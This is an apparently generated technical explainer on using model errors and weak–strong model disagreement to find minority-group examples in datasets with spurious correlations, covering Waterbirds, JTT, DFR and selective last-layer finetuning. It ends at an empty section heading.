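# Weak–strong disagreement as a signal for locating minority-group examples

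## What are minority groups, and why might disagreement between models reveal them?

Weak–strong disagreement is a difference in answers between a capable machine-learning model and the less capable model that supplied its training labels. It is a candidate signal for finding minority-group examples, the small part of a training set on which a convenient but misleading pattern points to the wrong answer. Models tend to do badly on these examples, and finding them normally requires someone who knows about the pattern to mark every example by hand. If disagreement identified them, nobody would have to do this. Whether it can is a separate question from what to do with the examples it finds.

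### Waterbirds and its four groups

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. The usual example is the Waterbirds dataset, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), in which models must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. A model that relies on the background alone will misclassify a waterbird on land, such as a pelican in a bamboo forest.

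Each combination of true class and background is a group. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, give the counts for the 4,795 training images:

| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

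The bottom two rows are the minority groups, 240 images or about 5% of the data. A rule that uses only the background classifies the other 4,555 images correctly, so it is 95% accurate on the training set even though it fails on every minority image. Standard training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) minimises the average loss over all examples, so it puts little pressure on a model to do better than that rule.

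For this reason researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of Pr( f(x) = y | example in g )

Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can differ widely. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% on the worst group. This average weights each group by its share of the training data, so errors on a group that makes up 1% of the images barely change it.

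The pattern can also occur in text. In one large dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to say whether the second sentence contradicts the first. Words such as "never" and "nothing" are disproportionately common in the contradictions, so a model can rely on those words instead of the meaning.

Groups for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer are usually small, but not always. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs that researchers use for predicting blond hair, with gender as the spurious attribute. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) lists women without blond hair as a minority group because the correlation links women with blondness. Yet the training set contains 71,629 such women, more than any other group. The term is clearer when it covers only groups that are small and for which the shortcut is wrong, which in CelebA leaves the 1,387 blond men.

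A group annotation records which group an example belongs to. It is separate from the class label and often expensive to collect. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues point out that annotating online comments for a toxicity classifier requires someone to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. That person also has to know beforehand that demographic identity is the attribute to worry about.

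### Training on a weaker model's labels

So far the class labels have been true. Weak-to-strong training drops that assumption. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, that of people supervising models more capable than themselves. They put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. The procedure runs as follows:

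1. Train a less capable model, the weak teacher, on a limited set of examples with true labels.
2. Have the teacher predict the class of each example in a second, usually larger set. These predictions are the weak labels, or pseudolabels.
3. Take a more capable model that has already learned general features from other data, the strong student, and fine-tune it (that is, continue its training) on the weak labels.

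Ideally, the student ends up more accurate than its teacher, because the weak labels only have to bring out what the student already learned in earlier training. But the student may instead learn to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues stress that these mistakes are harder to deal with than random label noise because they depend on the example. If a teacher consistently confuses two classes on one kind of image, the student can learn that error as easily as it would learn a correct pattern.

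Spurious correlations are an obvious source of systematic errors. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) points out that they can enter through both the labelled data used to train the teacher and the unlabelled data the teacher then labels. The paper gives each set its own minority fraction, η_ℓ for the labelled data and η_u for the unlabelled, which can differ. For instance, a hospital might train its teacher on scans from one machine and then apply it to scans from several.

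Suppose a teacher that relies on backgrounds gives an image of a waterbird in a forest the weak label "landbird". The image still belongs to the minority group, because the true class and the background define the group. But with the weak label, it looks like an ordinary landbird on land. Because the weak label hides the mismatch between bird and background, comparing it with the student's prediction could help find the image.

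### Why two predictors would part ways

The case for using disagreement rests on the observation that models tend to fit the easy pattern first when they stop training early or face some other limit on their complexity. On Waterbirds the easy pattern is the background, and *Agree to Disagree* (2022) attributes the overuse of backgrounds in standard training to this "simplicity bias". The training accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues recorded fit this account well. After one pass through the data, their standard network was right on 86.2% of the training images overall but on only 7.1% of the worst group. After 300 passes it was right on every training image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues leave open why early-stopped networks learn the shortcut so consistently, so the tendency has some evidence behind it but no settled theory.

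A toy model shows how the regularity could turn into disagreement. Code the true class y and the background b as +1 for water and −1 for land. Let m stand for how clearly the picture shows the bird's true class, and let a predictor answer with the sign of

m·y + r·b

where r is its reliance on the background. On a majority image b equals y, both terms push the same way, and the answer is right for any r so long as m is positive. On a minority image b equals −y, and the answer is right only if m is larger than r. Now take two predictors, with reliances r₁ < r₂. They give the same answer on every majority image that shows the bird properly, and they part ways on precisely those minority images for which r₁ < m < r₂.

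In this model, two predictors that rely equally on the background never disagree, however badly both do on the minority group. For them to disagree, one must rely on the background more than the other, but it does not matter which. Even then, they agree when the bird is so small or blurred that both fall back on the background, so disagreement will miss minority images of this kind.

The two predictors can also disagree on majority images. If a landbird in a majority image looks like a duck, m is negative, and the predictors disagree whenever −m lies between r₁ and r₂. Waterbirds has nineteen majority images for every minority one, so a modest number of odd-looking birds could make up much of the disagreement set.

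Liu, Dong and Lei assume that a weak teacher and a strong student differ in how much they rely on the shortcut. In their theory, the teacher's internal features heavily entangle information about the true class with information about the group, while the student's features partly separate the two. This assumption is plausible for better pre-trained models, but fine-tuning on the teacher's labels works against it, because every weak label that follows the background pushes the student to rely on the background too.

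### Four comparisons that look alike

Papers in this area use "disagreement", "error" and "uncertainty" for several quantities that are easy to confuse. In this section, xᵢ is the i-th example, yᵢ is its true label and ỹᵢ is its weak label. The symbols f and g stand for any two models and s for the strong student, each of which predicts a single class for each example.

Comparing a model with the true labels gives its error set:

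E = { i : f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ }

Just Train Twice uses this quantity. It trains one model, finds the examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. Finding the errors requires a true label for every example.

Comparing one model with another gives a disagreement set:

D = { i : f(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ) }

The formula doesn't use labels, so the examples can be unlabelled. A graded version ranks examples by the distance between the two models' predicted probabilities and selects those with the largest distance. Selective last-layer finetuning, the method of LaBonte and colleagues, uses such a ranking to choose the data for finetuning a network's final layer.

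Comparing the student with its weak label gives

W = { i : s(xᵢ) ≠ ỹᵢ }

This set has the same form as the error set, with ỹᵢ in place of yᵢ, but it is closer in meaning to D because ỹᵢ is just the teacher's prediction. It differs from D only in that training pushed the student towards agreement with that same prediction. Burns and colleagues report the complementary figure, student–supervisor agreement, as the fraction of test inputs on which the two give the same answer.

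The last comparison involves the student alone. Its confidence is how concentrated its predicted probabilities pₖ are over the classes k, and entropy is a common way to measure it:

H(xᵢ) = −Σₖ pₖ(xᵢ) log pₖ(xᵢ)

Low entropy means high confidence. The formula contains no label of any kind, true or weak.

For example, two forest images might both have the weak label "landbird". The student gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 on the first image. This prediction contradicts the weak label, so the image goes into W, but its entropy is only 0.20 (with natural logarithms), so a search for uncertain predictions would miss it. The student gives "landbird" a probability of 0.55 on the second image. This prediction agrees with the weak label, so the image doesn't go into W, even though its entropy of 0.69 is almost the highest possible with two classes. Disagreement and entropy can therefore select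 entirely different examples for the same student.

The distinction between E and W matters even more when someone acts on the flagged examples. An image in E has a correct label that the model failed to match, so giving it extra weight trains the model towards the right answer. For an image in W, if there are only two classes, either the student or the weak label is right, but the formula can't be used to determine which. If the student has correctly recognised the waterbird in the forest, extra weight on the image's weak label would train the student to call the bird a landbird.

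All three sets also depend on how long the models have trained and which examples are used. A network trained until it fits every label has an empty error set on its training data. If g is such a network, its answers on that data match the labels, so D equals the error set of f there. Similarly, if a student has fitted every weak label, W is empty on its training data, regardless of the teacher's errors. The comparison therefore needs a model that stopped training early, or examples that it did not train on.

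### Precision, recall and enrichment

Three numbers describe how well any of these signals finds the minority. Say a training set has 1,000 images, of which 50 belong to the minority, and a signal flags 100 images, of which 30 are minority images. Precision is the share of flagged images that belong to the minority, here 30/100 or 30%. Recall is the share of the minority that the signal flags, 30/50 or 60%. Enrichment is how many times more frequent the minority is among the flagged images than in the whole set:

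enrichment = precision ÷ base rate = 30% ÷ 5% = 6

Sixfold enrichment is strong evidence that the signal carries information, but seven in ten of the flagged images are still majority images. High enrichment can also occur with low recall. If the signal had flagged only five images, four of them from the minority, enrichment would have risen to 16 and recall would have fallen to 8%.

Enrichment also has a maximum, reached when every flagged image belongs to the minority, and this maximum depends on the base rate. Figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even on Waterbirds. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues compute precision and recall for the worst group, the 56 waterbirds on land, whose enrichment could reach at most 86. LaBonte and colleagues count both minority groups together and select from the validation images, where each class is split evenly between the backgrounds.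 About half of those images belong to the minority groups, so no signal could enrich them more than twofold.

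## How well do a model's errors pick out minority examples when the labels are true?

If the class labels are correct, the simplest way to look for minority examples is to train a model briefly and list the training examples it still gets wrong. Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice (JTT), starts with such a list. The datasets they used have group annotations, so they could check afterwards which groups the listed examples belonged to.

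### Just Train Twice, step by step

The method has four steps:

1. Train an identification model by standard training for T epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).
2. Collect this model's error set E.
3. Build a second training set that contains every example in E λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a final model on the second training set, again by standard training.

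The final model therefore minimises

J(θ) = λ · Σ_{i ∈ E} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ_{i ∉ E} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the loss on one example and θ stands for the model's parameters. Setting λ to 1 gives back standard training. Liu and colleagues chose T and λ with the help of a small validation set that did have group annotations. On Waterbirds they settled on 60 epochs and a weight of 100, and on CelebA on one epoch and a weight of 50.

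They also used two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, negation words correlate with contradictions. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, mentions of demographic identities correlate with toxicity. For each dataset, they defined the worst group as the one with the lowest test accuracy under standard training, and measured what fraction of it the error set contained. The last column below is calculated from their figures by dividing recall by enrichment, which gives the share of the training data that the method flags.

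| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Recall | Precision | Training data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | about 5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with negation | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments mentioning Christians | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | about 11% |

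Recall is high on three of the four datasets, but precision is low on all four. Results are weakest on MultiNLI, where the error set contains nearly a third of the training data and the worst group is only 2.2 times as common in it as in the data as a whole.

To judge how useful these lists were, Liu and colleagues compared JTT with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a method that needs a group annotation for every training example. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest one:

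min over θ of max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. In practice it keeps one weight per group and raises the weights of groups with high loss as training goes on. It serves as a rough ceiling for methods that have to guess the groups.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Standard training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
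| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

The Waterbirds figure for standard training is higher than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues found, probably because Liu and colleagues tuned every method, including standard training, for worst-group accuracy. On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. With JTT, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. These scores date from 2021 and are a better guide to how the methods compare than to what current models can reach.

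### What the error set contains

A precision of 19.1% raises the question of what the other four-fifths of the Waterbirds error set are. The published figures are enough to work it out. A recall of 87.5% means that the set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and if 49 images are 19.1% of the set, it has about 257 images. Multiplying each group's enrichment by its share of the training data gives the rest:

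| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Share of error set | Images in error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 15.92 | 19% | about 49 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.97 | 27% | about 69 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 53% | about 136 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 1% | about 4 |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. For the two minority groups combined, precision is about 46% and recall about 49%. The error set includes nearly all the waterbirds on land but omits most of the landbirds on water.

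Liu and colleagues suggest class imbalance as the reason. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a briefly trained model leans towards "landbird" whatever the background. The earlier toy model can represent this lean with one more term. Let the predictor answer with the sign of m·y + r·b − c, where c is a positive push towards "landbird". Then the clarity m that an image needs for a correct answer depends on its group:

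- more than r + c for a waterbird on land
- more than r − c for a landbird on water
- more than c − r for a waterbird on water
- more than −(r + c) for a landbird on land

If r is larger than c, meaning the background counts for more than the lean, these thresholds are in descending order. The error rates are in the same order, at about 88%, 37%, 13% and 0.1%.

The other datasets show the same effect, sometimes more strongly. Blond women make up about three-quarters of the CelebA error set because blond hair is the rare class, even though the correlation between hair and gender holds for them. On CivilComments, every group of toxic comments is about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the data, whichever identity the comments mention, and every group of non-toxic comments is less than a tenth as common. The error set is therefore almost all toxic comments and contains very few non-toxic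 comments that mention an identity, the ones the spurious correlation should harm. Liu and colleagues also report that balancing the two classes does about as well as group DRO on this dataset, so JTT's good score there is weak evidence that errors pick out minority groups.

When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set as false alarms, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. This may be because the removal let the second model learn a new shortcut, from water to "landbird". In the original data, waterbirds make up 85% of the images with a water background and fewer than 2% of those with a land background. After JTT repeats its error set 100 times, the figures are about 67% and 56%, so the background only weakly predicts the bird. If the waterbirds on water lose their extra weight, waterbirds make up only about 13% of the water images but still 56% of the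 land images.

Another test replaced each image in the error set with a random image from the same group, and worst-group accuracy hardly changed, at 86.0%. So JTT seems to need mostly an error set with roughly the right mix of groups, rather than particular informative images. The class imbalance in the errors happens to help produce that mix.

A further comparison used the true group annotations to give extra weight only to the two minority groups. Training with this perfect list gave a worst-group accuracy of only 75.9%, well below the result with JTT's imperfect list. With a weight of 19, each class would be evenly split between the two backgrounds, but 77% of the weighted data would still be landbirds. A signal that finds every minority example can therefore still lead to a poor model if the second stage doesn't account for class balance.

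### When to stop, and why the list should stay fixed

The number of training epochs, T, determines which errors remain. A model trained too briefly also gets many ordinary examples wrong, and one trained for too long makes hardly any errors. Liu and colleagues varied T from 20 to 100 on Waterbirds and found that worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower on either side. This range doesn't carry over to other settings. Sixty epochs counts as brief here only because the learning rate was very low and a strong penalty on large parameters (ℓ2 regularisation) limited how closely the model fit the data. On the text datasets, two epochs were enough.

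On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried updating the error set as the final model improved, recomputing it from that model's own mistakes every K epochs. Frequent updates lowered worst-group accuracy, to 77.1% with K at 10 and 72.1% with K at 20. With K at 30 and 50, it was 86.8% and 88.6%, as good as the fixed list or slightly better.

"Just Train Twice" (JTT) leaves the reason open, but a likely one is that once the extra weight has taught the model to classify waterbirds on land correctly, they leave the error set and lose that weight. The model can then drift back to relying on the background. The paper's results for CVaR DRO (CVaR stands for conditional value at risk) fit this explanation. That method constantly recomputes which fraction of the training examples has the highest loss and trains on those. Waterbirds on land made up a steady 19% of JTT's error set, but their share of the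 CVaR set swung between 1% and 10% during training. CVaR DRO reached 75.9% accuracy on the worst group.

### Small and shallow models as detectors

Stopping early is one way to keep a first model from learning too much. Language researchers had already tried others, mostly on MultiNLI. Besides negation, another well-known shortcut in MultiNLI is word overlap. If two sentences share many words, the first usually entails the second (if the first is true, the second must be too). The HANS test set contains only pairs with high word overlap, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of them.

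In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) trained a model for five epochs that averages word vectors and ignores word order, which makes it too simple to capture the sentences' meaning. They flagged the 63,390 of 392,703 training pairs that the model never classified correctly, or classified correctly and later misclassified. To check whether these were minority examples, they counted negation words and similar cues. In the whole dataset, 31.5% of contradictions contain one of these words, against 10.4% of other pairs. Among the flagged pairs, the figures were 9.9% and 11.5%, so the correlation nearly disappeared and slightly reversed.

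They then fine-tuned BERT, a much larger pre-trained language model, on the full data and afterwards on the flagged pairs alone. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. Using the same number of randomly chosen pairs gave only 63.6% on HANS, so the gain depended on which pairs the small model had flagged. Using forgettable examples that BERT had found itself gave 68.9%, which is lower than the small model's result by little more than the variation between runs.

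Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, kept the large model but reduced the data. They trained a copy of BERT for several epochs on a small random subset, about 2,000 pairs for MultiNLI, and applied it to the remaining training examples. The copy had never seen those examples, so it could not have memorised them, which avoids the problem of the empty error set. They also tried stopping a normal training run early. Unlike the overfitted copy, the resulting model gave its answers with little confidence, which made biased examples hard to tell from the rest.

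Each example then received the weight 1 − p, where p is the probability that the copy gave to the correct label. Combined with a schedule that slowly evened out the weights, this weighting raised HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 69.7%, about the same as the 69.2% from a detector that researchers designed around word overlap. When the task was to detect duplicate questions, the score for non-duplicates rose from 17.6 to 69.9 on a test set built to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, but the score for duplicates fell from 48.7 to 43.7.

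In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used TinyBERT, with 4 million parameters against the main model's 110 million, as a detector and sorted its 1,000 most confident errors on MultiNLI by hand. In 43% of them, the detector had answered "contradiction" and the second sentence contained a negation word. In another 43%, it had answered "entailment" and the sentences shared at least five words. Together, these two known shortcuts account for 86% of the confident errors. This is much higher than the precision of JTT's error set on the same dataset, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Sanh and colleagues took only the most confident errors, counted two shortcuts, and don't report how common high overlap is in the whole dataset.

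Sanh and colleagues used the errors by training the main model together with the frozen detector, adding the two models' scores for each class before turning them into probabilities. The main model learns almost nothing from an example when the detector is confident and right, because the sum is already correct, but it has to outweigh the detector's scores when the detector is confident and wrong. Accuracy rose from 27% to 56% on the half of HANS where the overlap shortcut fails, but fell from 98% to 81% on the other half.

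A further experiment tested how weak the detector should be. With a detector ten times larger, at 41 million parameters, the main model's accuracy was 97% where the shortcut fails, but only 3% where it holds and 28% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. The main model had learned to do the opposite of the shortcut. A strong detector confidently gets so many ordinary examples right that the main model learns very little from them, and the detector's few remaining errors have too much influence.

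### Grading the errors instead of listing them

An error set does not distinguish narrow mistakes from confident ones. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) uses a continuous score instead, and trains the biased model and the final model at the same time.

They first asked when a spurious correlation does harm. In one of their datasets, of coloured handwritten digits, 99% of the training images of each digit have the colour associated with it. A model trained on these images to name the digit got only 50.3% right on a test set without the correlation. The same kind of model got 96.4% right when its training data also lacked the correlation. A model trained to name the colour from the biased images got 99.97% right. The correlation is the same in both tasks, but colour is easier to learn than shape. Errors can therefore reveal minority examples only if the shortcut is easier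 to learn than the intended pattern, which is also when the shortcut does harm. In these harmful cases, the loss on minority images rose at first and began to fall only after the loss on majority images was close to zero.

To exploit this early phase, Nam and colleagues made the first model more biased than it would otherwise be. They trained it with the generalised cross-entropy loss,

(1 − p^q) / q

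where p is the probability given to the correct label and q is a number between 0 and 1. This multiplies the usual gradient for each example by p^q. With q at 0.7, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence and one at p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the model concentrates on what it already finds easy. Each example's weight in the final model is

loss of biased model ÷ (loss of biased model + loss of final model)

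which is close to 1 if only the biased model fails on it. With 99.5% of the coloured digits following the correlation, this raised accuracy on the balanced test set from 35.3% to 63.4%, above the 59.7% of group DRO. It did less well when Liu and colleagues tried it on their datasets, with a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.8% on CivilComments, barely above standard training. They suspect that updating two models in alternation makes training unstable.

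Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, went back to two separate stages but kept the graded score. After training a biased model with the same loss, they draw training examples for the final model with probability

(1 − p_bias(yᵢ | xᵢ)) ÷ Σⱼ (1 − p_bias(yⱼ | xⱼ))

where p_bias is the probability that the biased model gives to the true label. Their term for the numerator is "disagreement probability", but the disagreement is with the true label. It is therefore a graded version of the error set E, not of disagreement between two models.

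Suppose that 95 of 100 images belong to the majority, and that the biased model gives the true label a probability of 0.98 on these and 0.10 on the other five. Minority images then make up 70% of the draws. If the probability on majority images is 0.90 instead, the minority share drops to 32%. This share depends heavily on whether the model's probabilities are well calibrated, and the method includes a temperature setting to adjust them. On a set of face photographs in which only 0.5% of the training examples went against the correlation, Han and colleagues reported that accuracy on such examples improved by about 21% over standard training and 6% over the best rival method.

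The formula comes from an objective that minimises the larger of two average losses, one for the majority of examples, which follow the spurious correlation, and one for the minority that go against it. The derivation assumes that the minority's loss is always larger. Han and colleagues make this true at first by starting the final model from the biased model's parameters, but it may not stay true. With perfect knowledge of the groups, the formula would draw only minority examples, and on Waterbirds a model could fit those by predicting the opposite of what the background suggests. Sanh and colleagues' overly strong detector led to much the same failure, so imperfect probabilities may help the method.

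### When extra weight has no lasting effect

All these methods assume that giving an example more weight changes what the final model learns, but this isn't guaranteed in large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected the models early in training, but most of the effect had gone after 1,000 epochs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a given test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. However, the 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the chance variation.

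When a small model cannot fit all its training data, the importance weights on the examples affect where it makes mistakes. A large network can fit every example, so it does not have to trade errors on some examples for errors on others. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of how the effect of the weights fades. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to weights that change during training, so it covers group DRO as well as JTT, whose weights are fixed.

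Their argument is easiest to see for a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. At step t, training updates the parameters by

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η Σᵢ qᵢ(t) · xᵢ · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where η is the learning rate and qᵢ(t) is the weight of example i. Every update is a sum of multiples of the training inputs xᵢ, so the parameters can move only in directions that those inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point that training can reach in this way fits all the labels. The weights affect the route to that point and the speed, but any run that brings the training error to zero ends there, including one with equal weights. Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide neural networks, provided that each example's weight settles at a positive value. They also show that mild regularisation doesn't help. It has to be strong enough to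 noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

JTT worked on Waterbirds even though this theorem seems to rule it out. The theorem describes training that runs until the model fits every example, which Liu and colleagues prevented by training the final model with a strong ℓ2 penalty, a very low learning rate and a stopping point chosen for worst-group accuracy. Byrd and Lipton also found that ℓ2 regularisation restores some of the effect of example weights, whereas dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not. They point out that the actual effect of a weight then depends on an unrelated setting. So if giving flagged examples extra weight fails to improve a model, the cause may be how the model was trained rather than which examples were flagged.

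### Shortcut saturation

Minority examples that a model gets wrong can also gain influence over training without anyone reweighting them. Once the model has learned the shortcut, its loss on majority examples is close to zero, so they contribute almost nothing to further updates, while the misclassified minority examples still produce large gradients. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, call this shortcut saturation and studied it in small transformers. The models had to classify the sum of a list of five whole numbers as odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even.

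Chou and Hoang varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer. At 50%, the shortcut carries no information, and none of 30 two-layer models with two attention heads (the parts that select which inputs to combine) learned the true rule. At 90%, 23 of 30 did. Among single-layer models with one head, 10 of 30 learned the rule at 50% and none did at 90%. Chou and Hoang count a run as a success if, at any point in training, the model gets every example right on a test set where the shortcut always fails. Some of these models later did worse on that test set.

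At 90%, the gradient from minority examples was on average about 17 times as large as that from majority examples in the two-layer models, and about 9 times as large in the single-layer ones. The single-layer models kept relying on the shortcut, so a large minority gradient isn't enough by itself. In those models the two gradients pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, and when one group is nine times the size of the other, opposing gradients cancel at a ratio of nine. A second layer seems to let the network learn the true rule alongside the shortcut, though on one of the four tasks a single-layer model did better than any two-layer one.

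In Chou and Hoang's experiments at the 90% setting, models were soon almost perfect on held-out examples that fit the shortcut and almost always wrong on those that didn't, so their errors at that stage were nearly the same set as the minority examples. In the two-layer models that learned the rule, this phase lasted from a few hundred epochs to more than 10,000, depending on the random starting point. Chou and Hoang did not test JTT or any other reweighting method, and their tasks are far simpler than classifying photographs or text.

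## Does disagreement between two models work better than errors?

Once Just Train Twice (JTT) has its error set, it trains a whole network a second time. Refitting only the final layer of the trained network takes less compute. LaBonte and colleagues used this second approach to compare disagreement with errors, so their results depend partly on what refitting a final layer can do.

### What the final layer gets wrong

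A network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on. The final layer adds these up with a separate set of weights for each class k:

score of class k = Σⱼ wₖⱼ · hⱼ(x) + bₖ

When a network misclassifies a waterbird in a forest as a landbird, its features may contain too little information about the bird, or they may contain enough but the final layer weights the background more heavily. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue for the second explanation in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

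They trained a standard network on Waterbirds and measured its worst-group accuracy, which was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when plain grey replaced the background. A network trained without any minority images scored 38.4% and 94.0% on the same two tests. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. So the first two networks could recognise the birds almost as well as the third, but the background overrode what they had learned.

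These networks had already been trained on a large general image collection, which may have supplied the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested networks without pre-training, on images that join an easy picture (a handwritten 0 or 1) to a harder one. When the easy half always matched the label in training, the networks got every minority image wrong. But in two of the three versions, a new final layer could use their features to classify the harder half with high accuracy. The exception was the version with the hardest pictures, photographs of cars and trucks.

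Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way.
2. Take a small held-out set with group annotations and cut every group down to the size of the smallest.
3. Discard the final layer and fit a new one to this balanced set, leaving the features unchanged.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. These results are about as good as group DRO's, and DFR used far fewer group annotations.

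The approach doesn't always work so well. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that on MultiNLI, refitting the final layer lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9% and barely changed that of RoBERTa, a similar language model. Kirichenko and colleagues had found a rise from 65.9% to 74.7% with BERT on the same dataset. The worst group in *UNMASK* has only 87 test pairs, but the drop amounts to about 21 more errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) extends DFR to features from all layers of the network, in case the last layer has lost useful information. Most of the selected features came from the deeper layers.

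### Selective last-layer finetuning

DFR needs group annotations to build its balanced set. LaBonte and colleagues designed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) to replace them with a signal from the models themselves. For each held-out example x, a cost function c compares two outputs, f(x) and g(x). SELF selects the n examples with the highest cost, which is the set D that maximises

Σ_{x in D} c(f(x), g(x)), with |D| = n

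It then obtains the true class labels of these n examples and finetunes the final layer on them, starting from its existing weights. During finetuning, each class appears equally often.

The four variants differ in which outputs they compare:

| Variant | First output | Second output | True labels needed for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Fully trained model | True label | All held-out examples |
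| Early-stop misclassification | Early-stopped model | True label | All held-out examples |
| Dropout disagreement | Fully trained model | Same model with parts of its final layer switched off at random | None |
| Early-stop disagreement | Fully trained model | Early-stopped model | None |

The first two variants use the usual classification loss (cross-entropy). The other two use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. Early-stop misclassification uses the same signal as JTT, but ranks held-out examples by their loss instead of listing training errors.

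LaBonte and colleagues held out half of each dataset's validation set. They tried 20, 100 and 500 for n, and early-stopped models from 10%, 20% and 50% of the way through training. They chose among these settings using group annotations on the other half of the validation set. Even with 500 labels for every dataset, the disagreement variants would use only 2,000 of the 74,355 held-out labels, or 2.7%. The share is larger on Waterbirds, where the held-out set has 600 images.

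| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training with balanced classes | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Class-balanced retraining of the final layer | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF, random selection | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| SELF, misclassification | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| SELF, early-stop misclassification | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
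| SELF, dropout disagreement | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| SELF, early-stop disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The CivilComments figures are not comparable with those for JTT because LaBonte and colleagues merged all the demographic identities into one attribute, leaving four groups.

Averaged over the four datasets, early-stop disagreement scores 81.7%, and the two error-based variants score 77.6% and 77.9%. Nearly all of this difference comes from CivilComments, where disagreement does much better. On the other three datasets, it does about as well as errors with far fewer labels, averaging 82.5%, compared with 82.6% for misclassification and 82.0% for early-stop misclassification.

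Random selection averages 79.2%, higher than both error-based variants and level with dropout disagreement. On CivilComments it scores 80.5%, more than any of the four signals. Each figure is a mean of only three runs, and the standard deviation for random selection is 6.4 points on CelebA and 4.0 on MultiNLI. Early-stop disagreement varies less on CelebA (0.9 points), and this consistency may matter as much as its 3.7-point lead there.

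### Which signal finds the worst group?

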